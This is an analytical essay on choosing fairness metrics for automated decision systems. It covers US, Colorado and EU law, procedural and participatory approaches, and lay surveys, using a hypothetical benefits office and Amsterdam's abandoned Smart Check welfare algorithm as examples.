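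Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because liability will remain. Rejected applicants can still sue, and courts can still use the four-fifths ratio as a calculation. But employers would lose an official indication of which disparities are likely to cause legal trouble.

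### State law

States can go further than the federal government, although the executive order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees or applicants. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a law signed on 14 May 2026 removed that duty before it took effect.

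The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people that they use such a system. Within 30 days of a decision that harms someone, they must explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained human who has the authority to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start date.

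The Colorado law leaves the choice of a metric entirely open. It protects due process, which a claimant may want just as much as equal error rates. Complying with the law is no defence against liability under the state's older anti-discrimination laws. It also excludes some fraud-prevention technology, so a benefits office in Colorado might not have to explain its flags. That could depend on whether a court regards searching for errors as fraud prevention.

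### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A complainant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the organisation must then prove there was none. For race, the law covers social security as well as employment, so it would apply to a European benefits office.

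Direct discrimination is allowed only under narrow exceptions, and being accurate does not justify it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a provision that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when reliable statistics supported the difference. Different cut-offs for ethnic groups would usually be direct discrimination too, unless they qualified as positive action to compensate for disadvantage. The Court has kept that exception narrow. It rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented (*Kalanke*, 1995), but accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose the man for reasons specific to him (*Marschall*, 1997). A cut-off that software applies automatically looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

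The case closest to the benefits office is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres high in a mostly Roma district, saying people there often tampered with them. Elsewhere, its meters were less than two metres high. The Court said this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. If not, the company still had to show that it could not protect its meters in a less harmful way, and that the harm was not out of proportion to the benefit. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but stressed that the policy was stigmatising and affected everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with a meter.

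Under *CHEZ*, it would not be enough for a benefits office to say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups. The office would also have to show that it needs to investigate so many blameless people in group A, and that a less intrusive check would not find the errors. The legal question therefore depends partly on how much harm an investigation does, which none of the group metrics measures.

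### Whether software can apply the European test

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no one can turn this test into a fixed metric. Judges decide case by case what the disadvantage is, which groups to compare, how large a gap must be and what evidence to accept, and their answers can change the result. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to be protected against unfair dismissal in the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice thought the gap looked too small, but added that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for years. The British judges later found a disparate effect but decided that the government had justified it.

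Wachter and colleagues value this flexibility because discrimination takes new forms, and a fixed threshold would let organisations design systems that barely meet it. They still want judges and developers to have consistent statistics, so they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It divides people into categories relevant to the decision and, within each category, compares a group's share of those who lose out with its share of those who do not.

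In the benefits office, group A makes up 67% of flagged claimants and 45% of the rest. Among claimants with faulty files, A makes up 67% of both the flagged and the unflagged, so the disparity disappears. Among those with sound files, it remains, at 67% and 44%. A court must decide whether it is right to separate faulty files from sound ones, and whether unequal suspicion of honest claimants is justified, because the statistic can't settle either question.

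An office has to settle on a rule long before any court sees it, so it has good reason to want clearer guidance. If judges have never stated a threshold, "it depends on the context" gives engineers little help, and some of the inconsistency in the cases may reflect poor reasoning by judges rather than sensitivity to the facts. These points don't refute the main argument, because a clear threshold for the size of the gap would still leave open whether the gap is justified.

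Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased software as indirect discrimination. If a system penalises something that only, or almost only, one group has, it may discriminate directly even though nobody intended it. The organisation could not then defend the system as a proportionate way of pursuing its aims, so much of the case-by-case test would no longer apply. This makes the law easier to apply to software that has learned an obvious stand-in for sex or race. It helps less with the benefits office, whose software may rely on many facts that both groups share in different proportions.

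"Appropriate and necessary" expresses a concept that the Court of Justice often leaves national judges to apply. In later work, Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law has a more definite conception, substantive equality, which aims to correct existing disadvantage. They argue that metrics such as equal error rates need special justification because they treat recorded outcomes as correct. This is a plausible account of the law's purpose. But the directives let organisations justify a disadvantage, so they do not require equal outcomes, and a court could accept equal error rates if the records were sound.

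### What "fairly" means in data protection law

The clearest example of a law that appeals to fairness is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". In *Fairness as crowd-pleaser*, Bygrave (2025) explains why some scholars suspect that the word "fairly" adds almost nothing. It appears alongside terms that could cover the same requirements, and Wachter and Mittelstadt have argued that it is essentially a stand-in for transparency. Legislators also have a reason to keep it vague, since people who disagree about the purpose of data protection can all vote for fairness.

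Bygrave thinks the word "fairness" does have a core meaning, which is that an organisation must take account of all the interests that its use of data affects and must not let one override the rest. By that standard, a benefits office that considered only how much money it recovered would act unfairly, even if it published every detail of its software. Bygrave concedes that the principle offers little guidance in advance, and warns that people may become cynical about fairness if lawmakers keep using it to postpone hard choices.

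Regulators have since explained in more detail what fairness requires. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises that processing must not be unjustifiably harmful, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. In 2023 it required the Irish regulator to find that TikTok had treated children unfairly by using pop-ups that steered them towards making their accounts and videos public. The regulator also found separate failures of transparency, so fairness added a requirement beyond transparency. But the decision was about manipulation and would not help an office choose between predictive parity and equal error rates.

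### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the word "fairness". Bygrave notes that fairness was one of four principles in the ethics guidelines on which the Act builds, but that the Act's binding provisions refer instead to ideas such as fundamental rights. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used to decide on jobs, credit and public benefits, must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and try to prevent and correct them. The Act doesn't specify which metric reveals such a bias and relies on non-discrimination law for that, so the case-by-case test applies here too.

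These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, so a benefits office could keep its present software for several years before the Act's rules on bias apply to it. Non-discrimination and data protection law already apply to it.

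An office can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to them, but data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment's new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep it secure, restrict its reuse, withhold it from outsiders, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a does not itself oblige the organisations it newly covers to look for bias.

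## Who should choose, and on what grounds

The law seldom names a fairness metric, so by default an engineer chooses one. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (Skirpan and Gorelick, 2017) objects that any engineer with a dataset can build a notion of fairness into a system without consulting the people it affects. According to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), specialists usually pick one or two legally protected traits, apply a popular metric or the one their organisation used last time, and accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points or a selection ratio of at least 80%.

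Habit is a poor justification for a choice that moves burdens from some people to others. The benefits office has at least four better options. A responsible body could argue for one conception of fairness and publish its reasons. A public procedure could produce a decision that the losers have reason to accept. The people affected could design the rule themselves, or the parties could each give up an equal amount.

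### A responsible body that gives its reasons

The office could refer the choice to a minister, a board or a tribunal and ask them to decide as Dworkin's judge would. The decision-maker would hear the ministry and the claimants' group, decide which conception of fairness best explains the cases both sides agree on, and publish an opinion that answers the losing side's arguments. When a similar question came up later, the decision-maker would have to apply the same principle or explain why not.

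When the board gives written reasons for its choice, claimants can check them. Suppose the board writes that an honest person should not be more likely to lose her payments because of her group. A claimant can then ask why the board lets the housing office do exactly that. If the board had only voted, she would have no reasons to examine.

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns 2017) argues that people who make automated decisions owe a justification to those subject to them. Under the ideal of public reason, that justification should rely on principles that people with different moral and religious views can all accept. A board could not defend extra checks on group A by citing a religious doctrine about the group's character. But "investigators should go where the evidence is strongest" and "honest people should share the risk equally" both seem acceptable, so public reason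 does not settle the office's main dispute.

The main weakness of this approach is that it gives a few people authority over a question they may get wrong. Dworkin's view that such questions have right answers is a reason to look for them, but it doesn't show that this board will find them. Its members probably don't live on benefits, and a clever drafter can write a persuasive opinion for whichever metric is cheapest. Judges are usually independent of the parties, and a higher court can overrule them, but an office that chooses its own metric has neither safeguard. If the board members disagree, they will have to vote.

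### A fair public procedure

Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), assumes that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about metrics, and asks what would make a decision acceptable to someone who thinks it is wrong. Wong takes the answer from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who studied the rationing of health care. Even rich countries can't pay for every treatment, and no detailed principle that everyone accepts ranks the patients' claims. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for a procedure that would give a patient good reason to accept a refusal. Adapted to algorithms, it has four conditions:

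- Publicity: the decision-maker publishes its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language what the system will do to each group, and regards the choice as illegitimate if it doesn't.
- Relevance: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they were looking for terms they could justify to each other.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
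- Regulation: public rules ensure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions, even if it is a private company.

Critics objected that Daniels and Sabin never defined "fair-minded". Wong favours replacing the relevance condition with one by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, the decision-maker looks for the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. Impersonal benefits, such as greater efficiency for society as a whole, cannot override the claims of the people worst affected.

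Badano's condition implies fairly clearly that the benefits office should equalise false positive rates by opening fewer files in A rather than by investigating more blameless people in B. Those people would have a strong complaint, whereas each taxpayer would bear only a tiny share of the cost of opening fewer files. The condition is harder to apply to COMPAS, because releasing more defendants may expose particular people to violent crime, and Wong notes that they could call this unfair too. Wong concedes that the condition provides no standard for deciding between competing claims.

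The case for the procedure rests on the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. Wong reports Arvind Narayanan's observation that different metrics serve different people, such as judges and defendants. An expert who chooses the metric therefore also chooses whose interests come first.

But a discussion may end without a decision. Someone must choose the participants, decide when to stop, and settle any remaining disputes, and the four conditions don't specify how. Wong leaves open who should take part, and worries that a demand for rational argument may exclude people who express themselves in other ways, such as by telling their own story. A fair procedure can also produce an unfair result, and the right of appeal helps only if someone notices the mistake.

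### Rules built by the people affected

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue to let people design an algorithm for their own community. The Pittsburgh charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poor areas could mean longer drives, so the charity had to decide how much extra driving a more equal distribution was worth.

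The algorithm used the judgments of 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant: three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors. Software worked out how much weight each participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.

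Of the fifteen people who completed every session, ten chose the model the software had learned from their answers, and five chose their own rules. Lee and colleagues describe a man who kept his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his later answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles, not from decisions about individual cases.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a method called the Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, each model gives m − k points to the one it ranks in place k. Suppose one model ranks three pantries in the order a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Pantry a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3, and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins. A staff member sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

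All but one of the participants thought some groups' votes should count for more. On average, they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. One staff member's vote counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's choices | Participants' algorithm |
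|---|---|---|
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | 5% | 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all receive the same, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm distributed the food more evenly than the charity had, without making the drives longer. Random choice would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, but would have ignored need. Staff using the system could still reject its suggestions.

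Participation also showed the charity's staff that some volunteers cared as much about recipients' needs as about short drives. The staff had assumed that short drives mattered most to volunteers. Participants trusted the algorithm more because they had helped build it, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

The hardest question is who gets to vote. The people who ate the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how the charity worked. All but one of the participants were white. *WeBuildAI* is unusually open about such choices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory AI projects vary widely and lack a shared set of principles. A benefits office would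 have to decide how much a claimant's vote should count compared with a taxpayer's, and people would also disagree about which weighting was fair.

The participants at 412 Food Rescue all wanted to help needier organisations and keep journeys reasonable, and differed mainly in how they weighted these aims. Lee and colleagues have not tested their method on a polarised group. If a ministry and a claimants' group hold rival conceptions of fairness, averaging their models may produce a rule that neither can defend. Wong objects that adding up preferences leaves out the exchange of reasons, through which people learn from those who are worst affected. The answers can also depend on how the question is asked. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote general rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared individual cases.

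### Equal concessions

Parties who can't agree may still be able to make equal concessions. *Fairness as Equal Concession* (van Nood and Yeomans, 2021) proposes this, adapting the idea from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. In any joint arrangement, most people would have preferred something a little different. McMahon thinks the arrangement is fair when everyone has given up about the same amount, with each person judging the size of her own concession.

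Van Nood and Yeomans add that concessions from earlier rounds count. If courts have treated a group harshly for decades, it has already given up a great deal, and asking both sides for an equal sacrifice today would ignore that. In their example of skin cancer software trained mostly on white patients, every patient accepts some loss of reliability when the software judges her by general patterns, but non-white patients lose much more. For African-American patients, this comes on top of worse treatment by the health system in the past.

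To use this idea, the office would ask each party what it wanted, what it would lose under each option and what it had given up before. It would then adjust the rule until no party had conceded noticeably more than the others, and repeat this as circumstances changed. Nobody has to pretend to be neutral or accept a shared theory of fairness. The idea also explains why a rule that looks balanced on its own can seem unfair to people who remember the previous one.

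Suppose the claimants' group wants the office to open fewer files in A until the false positive rate there falls from 20% to 8.9%, the rate in B. The ministry wants to keep every flag. If they meet halfway, at 14.4%, and half of the flags in A are still correct, the office will investigate 44 fewer blameless people and miss 44 more faulty files. The two sides may still not have conceded equally, because a family that waits three months for its money loses more than the public does from a small overpayment. And if blameless people in A have put up with the higher rate for ten years, van Nood and Yeomans would probably expect the ministry to give up more this time.

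However, nobody has a unit for measuring concessions, and a party can gain by exaggerating its demands. If the ministry began by asking for twice as many flags, returning to the present number would look like a sacrifice. Giving ground on some demands should earn no credit. An official who wants to investigate people by surname makes no concession by agreeing to do it half as often. Van Nood and Yeomans leave the meaning of "equal concession" to be worked out in each case, so the idea is better suited to exposing a lopsided deal than to choosing a metric.

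### What lay people call fair

If most people already favoured one metric, the office might simply adopt it. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, argue that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the setting. They recruited 100 online workers to judge predictions of future crime and 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each question described ten imaginary people, giving their race, sex and true outcomes, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The participant had to choose the more discriminatory algorithm. After at most 20 questions, a program estimated which of four definitions best matched the person's answers:

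| | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

This surprised Srivastava and colleagues, who had expected people to care about error rates for crime and accuracy for cancer. But demographic parity is the easiest of the four to check by eye, because it ignores the true outcomes. In a smaller trial that displayed the disparities for each definition on screen, demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. One participant wondered afterwards whether it is discriminatory to predict correctly.

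People's answers also depended on what was at stake. Srivastava and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to overall accuracy for skin cancer than for flu. The options included one algorithm with 99% accuracy for men and 89% for women, and another with 86% for both. The second was less accurate for both women and men, so choosing it would have been levelling down.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues got a different answer with a different task in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018). They asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200. People rated the proportional split fairer than an equal one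 at every pair of rates, and fairer than giving everything to one applicant when the rates were not too far apart.

In a second study, 1,800 other people also saw the applicants' race, and the proportional split was again the most popular overall. When the repayment rates were far apart, people rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate above an equal split, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for affirmative action. They call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", which is different from the calibration of a risk score.

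One experiment suggests that people want equal results for groups whatever the truth about individuals, while the other suggests that people want shares in proportion to merit. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because a loan officer can divide money between applicants, but a court must either detain a defendant or not. A 2020 survey by Harrison and colleagues, which van Nood and Yeomans cite, conflicts more closely with the finding about equal results. Its participants considered a system like COMPAS biased if it equalised outcomes but produced false positive rates that disadvantaged African-Americans. *Statistical Equity* (2020) compared a definition related to affirmative action with ordinary parity in four scenarios. Online workers strongly preferred the definition related to affirmative action in two scenarios but not in the other two.

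More recent work helps explain why the answers vary. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate software that detects cancer in two unnamed races. They varied how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, and how much data was available for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, or when participants didn't know their accuracy, they preferred software that worked equally well for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the final software to preserve the difference.

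Participants were therefore more tolerant of the gap if they thought cancer was harder to detect in one race than if they thought too little data had been collected. But Tong and colleagues also report that people were especially accepting of gaps that matched an imbalance in the data, which is hard to reconcile with this. The sample wasn't typical of the public, since Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups. One of the options participants rated was also as accurate for both races as the better of the separate models, so anyone who thought it fairer to preserve the gap was preferring software that was worse for one race and no better for the other.

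Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating system, using a dataset of 1,000 people. Each participant chose which characteristics to protect, which metric to apply to each one and how large a gap to allow. Participants protected many characteristics that the law doesn't, matched different metrics to different characteristics, and set stricter limits than specialists usually do. Some preferred to design their own metrics. The study is too small to show how common these views are, but it suggests that asking people to pick one metric from a list misses much of what they think.

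Surveys can also confuse the fairness of the software with the fairness of the institution that uses it. Someone could reasonably consider a bail algorithm unfair but still prefer it to her country's current judges. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated separately how fair an algorithm for hiring or bail was and how fair such decisions would be in their country if it were in use.

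### Why a majority cannot settle it

Suppose a perfect survey found that 80% of the public favoured demographic parity. The office would have good reason to take this seriously, since people may refuse to co-operate with a system they consider unfair. But the survey would not show that demographic parity is fair. When someone decides whether an algorithm is discriminatory, she is judging the algorithm, not guessing what other people will answer. If she learns that most people disagree, she has a reason to think again, but the majority may be wrong.

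Fairness also has to protect people from majorities. If B had nine times as many claimants as A, a vote among claimants could leave the extra suspicion on A indefinitely. Dworkin similarly argued in his 1972 essay that a majority that decides what constitutional rights people have against it is a judge in its own cause. Gallie would not let the majority settle the question either, since the most popular team in his imaginary sport is only the "effective" champion.

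Surveys are more useful as evidence for the argument. They can identify cases that nearly everyone considers unfair, which any proposed conception should explain. They can also show, as Tong and colleagues found, that people's judgements depend on a belief about the cause of a gap, and the office can investigate that belief.

### Compromise and checkerboard laws

Parties who are tired of arguing may favor a compromise that gives each side part of what it wants. In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin objected to some compromises of this kind, which he called "checkerboard" laws. He imagined a parliament, divided over abortion, that bans it for women born in even years and allows it for women born in odd years. Each side might prefer this law to total defeat, yet almost everyone would find it unacceptable.

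Dworkin's explanation was that a government should treat everyone according to one coherent set of principles, a virtue he called integrity. No principle could justify giving a woman a right because of her year of birth. He accepted arbitrary lines where no principle is at stake, such as banning parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. He also accepted bargaining over which principle to adopt, as long as the resulting law applies the chosen principle consistently.

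Dworkin was writing about legislation, so applying his argument to fairness metrics goes beyond what he claimed. Suppose the office goes halfway between predictive parity and equal false positive rates by flagging another 50 blameless people in B, instead of the 100 needed to equalize the rates. The false positive rate in B rises to 14.4%, against 20% in A, and 38% of the flags in B are correct, against 50% in A. The office couldn't tell one of those 50 people that the evidence against her was as strong as for people flagged in A, or that she ran the same risk as blameless people there. It could tell her only that the ministry and the claimants' group had compromised, which makes the policy look like a checkerboard law.

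Opening fewer files in A until the rate there fell to 14.4% would be easier to defend. The office wants both to spare honest people and to find errors, and even someone with a single, coherent conception of fairness may have to balance these aims. She could argue that large inequalities matter much more than small ones, so closing the second half of the gap is not worth another 44 missed files. But if the office chose 14.4% only because it was halfway, the objection would apply here too. A margin of a point or two to allow for chance doesn't compromise any principle.

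Using different metrics in different offices raises the same problem. If a ministry used predictive parity in its northern offices and equal false positive rates in its southern ones just to satisfy both camps, a claimant's protection would depend on her address. But one principle about harm could justify both rules if northern offices suspended payments during an investigation and southern ones only made a phone call. Separate governments could also choose differently, since Dworkin thought integrity applies within a political community, not between communities. A short trial in randomly chosen offices might be acceptable if its purpose was to find out which rule to use everywhere.

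An obvious objection to Dworkin is that partial justice can be better than none. If justice requires equal false positive rates, adopting them in half of the offices protects more people than adopting them nowhere. Dworkin conceded that someone who can rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners should still rescue those. The office may therefore have to weigh integrity against helping the people who would benefit from a compromise.

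Supporters of equal concession also reply that sharing sacrifices equally is itself a principle. That may satisfy the ministry and the claimants' group, since each gave something up and got something in return, but it would not satisfy the 50 people in B, who took no part in the bargain and got nothing from it.

### A record of the decision

However the benefits office decides, it should record enough for an outsider to challenge the decision later. Skirpan and Gorelick think a system can be fair only if its designers justify their definition of fairness for the setting and give the people affected a way to accept or reject it. They also want designers to ask whether it is fair to build the system at all, so the record should begin with that question. One reason to use the software is that half of the files it flags are faulty, compared with 15% of all files, so it finds errors with far fewer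 investigations than random checks would need.

The record should then state the conception of fairness in words, separately from the metric. The conception might be that an honest claimant should not be more likely to lose her payments for three months because of the group she belongs to. The metric might be a gap of no more than two percentage points between the groups' false positive rates, with neither rate rising above its present level. Without the stated conception, a later manager could not tell whether a new metric served the same purpose.

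The reasons come next, including how the conception explains the cases that everyone agrees on and what the lawyers advised. The office must also describe the alternatives it rejected and what each would have cost or saved:

| Option | Blameless people investigated (A, B) | Faulty files found, of 300 | Correct flags (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present software | 160, 80 | 240 | 50%, 50% |
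| Flag more blameless people in B | 160, 180 | 240 | 50%, 31% |
| Open fewer files in A | 71, 80 | 151 | 50%, 50% |
| Go halfway in A | 116, 80 | 196 | 50%, 50% |

Suppose the office decides to open fewer files in A, and its lawyers confirm that it can do so without an unlawful separate cut-off. Compared with the present software, this would spare another 89 blameless people an investigation but miss another 89 faulty files. If the average error is £300, the missed files would cost about £26,700, minus the savings from 178 fewer investigations. The record should include the strongest argument against the decision, preferably in the words of someone who holds it. Here, a supporter of the present software might write that the office will find only 36% of the faulty files in A, compared with 80% in B.

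The record also has to name who made the decision, who may challenge it and who will hear the challenge. Claimants, caseworkers and the groups that represent them should be able to object, and someone outside the office should hear their objections within a fixed time. A claimant can't easily work out her group's false positive rate herself, so the office would have to publish the rates regularly.

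Finally, the office should list in advance what would reopen the decision, such as payments no longer stopping during investigations, a recheck showing that many recorded errors in A were not real, or the average missed error rising above £1,000. A fixed review date would cover changes that nobody expected. New arguments should count as well as new figures. If someone describes a case that everyone considers unfair but the chosen conception would allow, the office should reconsider, even if it is meeting its target.

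## How organisations have chosen, and what went wrong

Amsterdam, LinkedIn and Meta have all faced the benefits office's problem in practice. Each chose a definition of fairness and built it into software, and outsiders have been able to check at least some of the results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to decide which welfare applications needed an investigation, a job that caseworkers were doing by hand. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank records, summon her to a meeting or visit her home, and the investigation may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people, find more errors and save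 €2.4 million a year.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. But it was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices.

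The city decided that the software would be fair if the people it wrongly flagged made up the same share of every group. It had considered predictive parity, but thought that metric was too narrowly about the efficiency of the predictions. Officials were more worried about the harm of needless investigations and wanted to spread it evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's code, gives these results for the first version:

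| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of blameless applicants (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city's metric resembles the false positive rate, but it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. This makes the disparity look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when everyone is counted, but 70% more likely when we count only people whose applications did not need investigating. The same software was unfair to Dutch applicants by predictive parity, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

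The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating, if the city's labels were right. If the city had reduced the wrong flags in the non-Dutch group to 13.7% of its members, the software would have passed, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. "Spreading the burden evenly" could mean equal rates of wrong flags among all applicants or among blameless ones, and an applicant who knows that her papers are in order would probably prefer the second.

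The first version also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city then tested its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

### The reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to correct the software by changing how much it learned from each past case. For non-Western applicants, cases that had needed investigation counted for less, and those that had not needed it counted for more. For Western applicants, the city did the reverse. This weakened any link the software had learned between errors and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

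By the city's metric, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and people without children. Better predictions can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in regarding such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting old cases, though, gave the software no new information to predict with.

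The City of Amsterdam announced in a public register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. From June to August 2023, the city tried the software on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

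The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the cases the software learned from needed investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias.

Some of that bias may have been due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error, which would be about 3.6 points. A pilot of this size can show that software flags too many people, but it is a weak test of whether a moderate gap between groups is real.

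### Who objected, and why the city stopped

The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but after six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate.

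The city asked whether Smart Check distributed mistakes fairly, while the Participation Council asked whether welfare applicants should face such software at all. No choice of metric could have answered the Council's question. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council's members would ever have agreed, and thought they were afraid of another scandal.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting. He argued that even if it helped migrants as a whole, the software could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city's bias analysis missed a disparity between parents and other applicants, which supports his argument. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

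In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" software with so much bias. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve the software. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

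Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city had tested them and found them biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times before the Pulitzer Center published its account.

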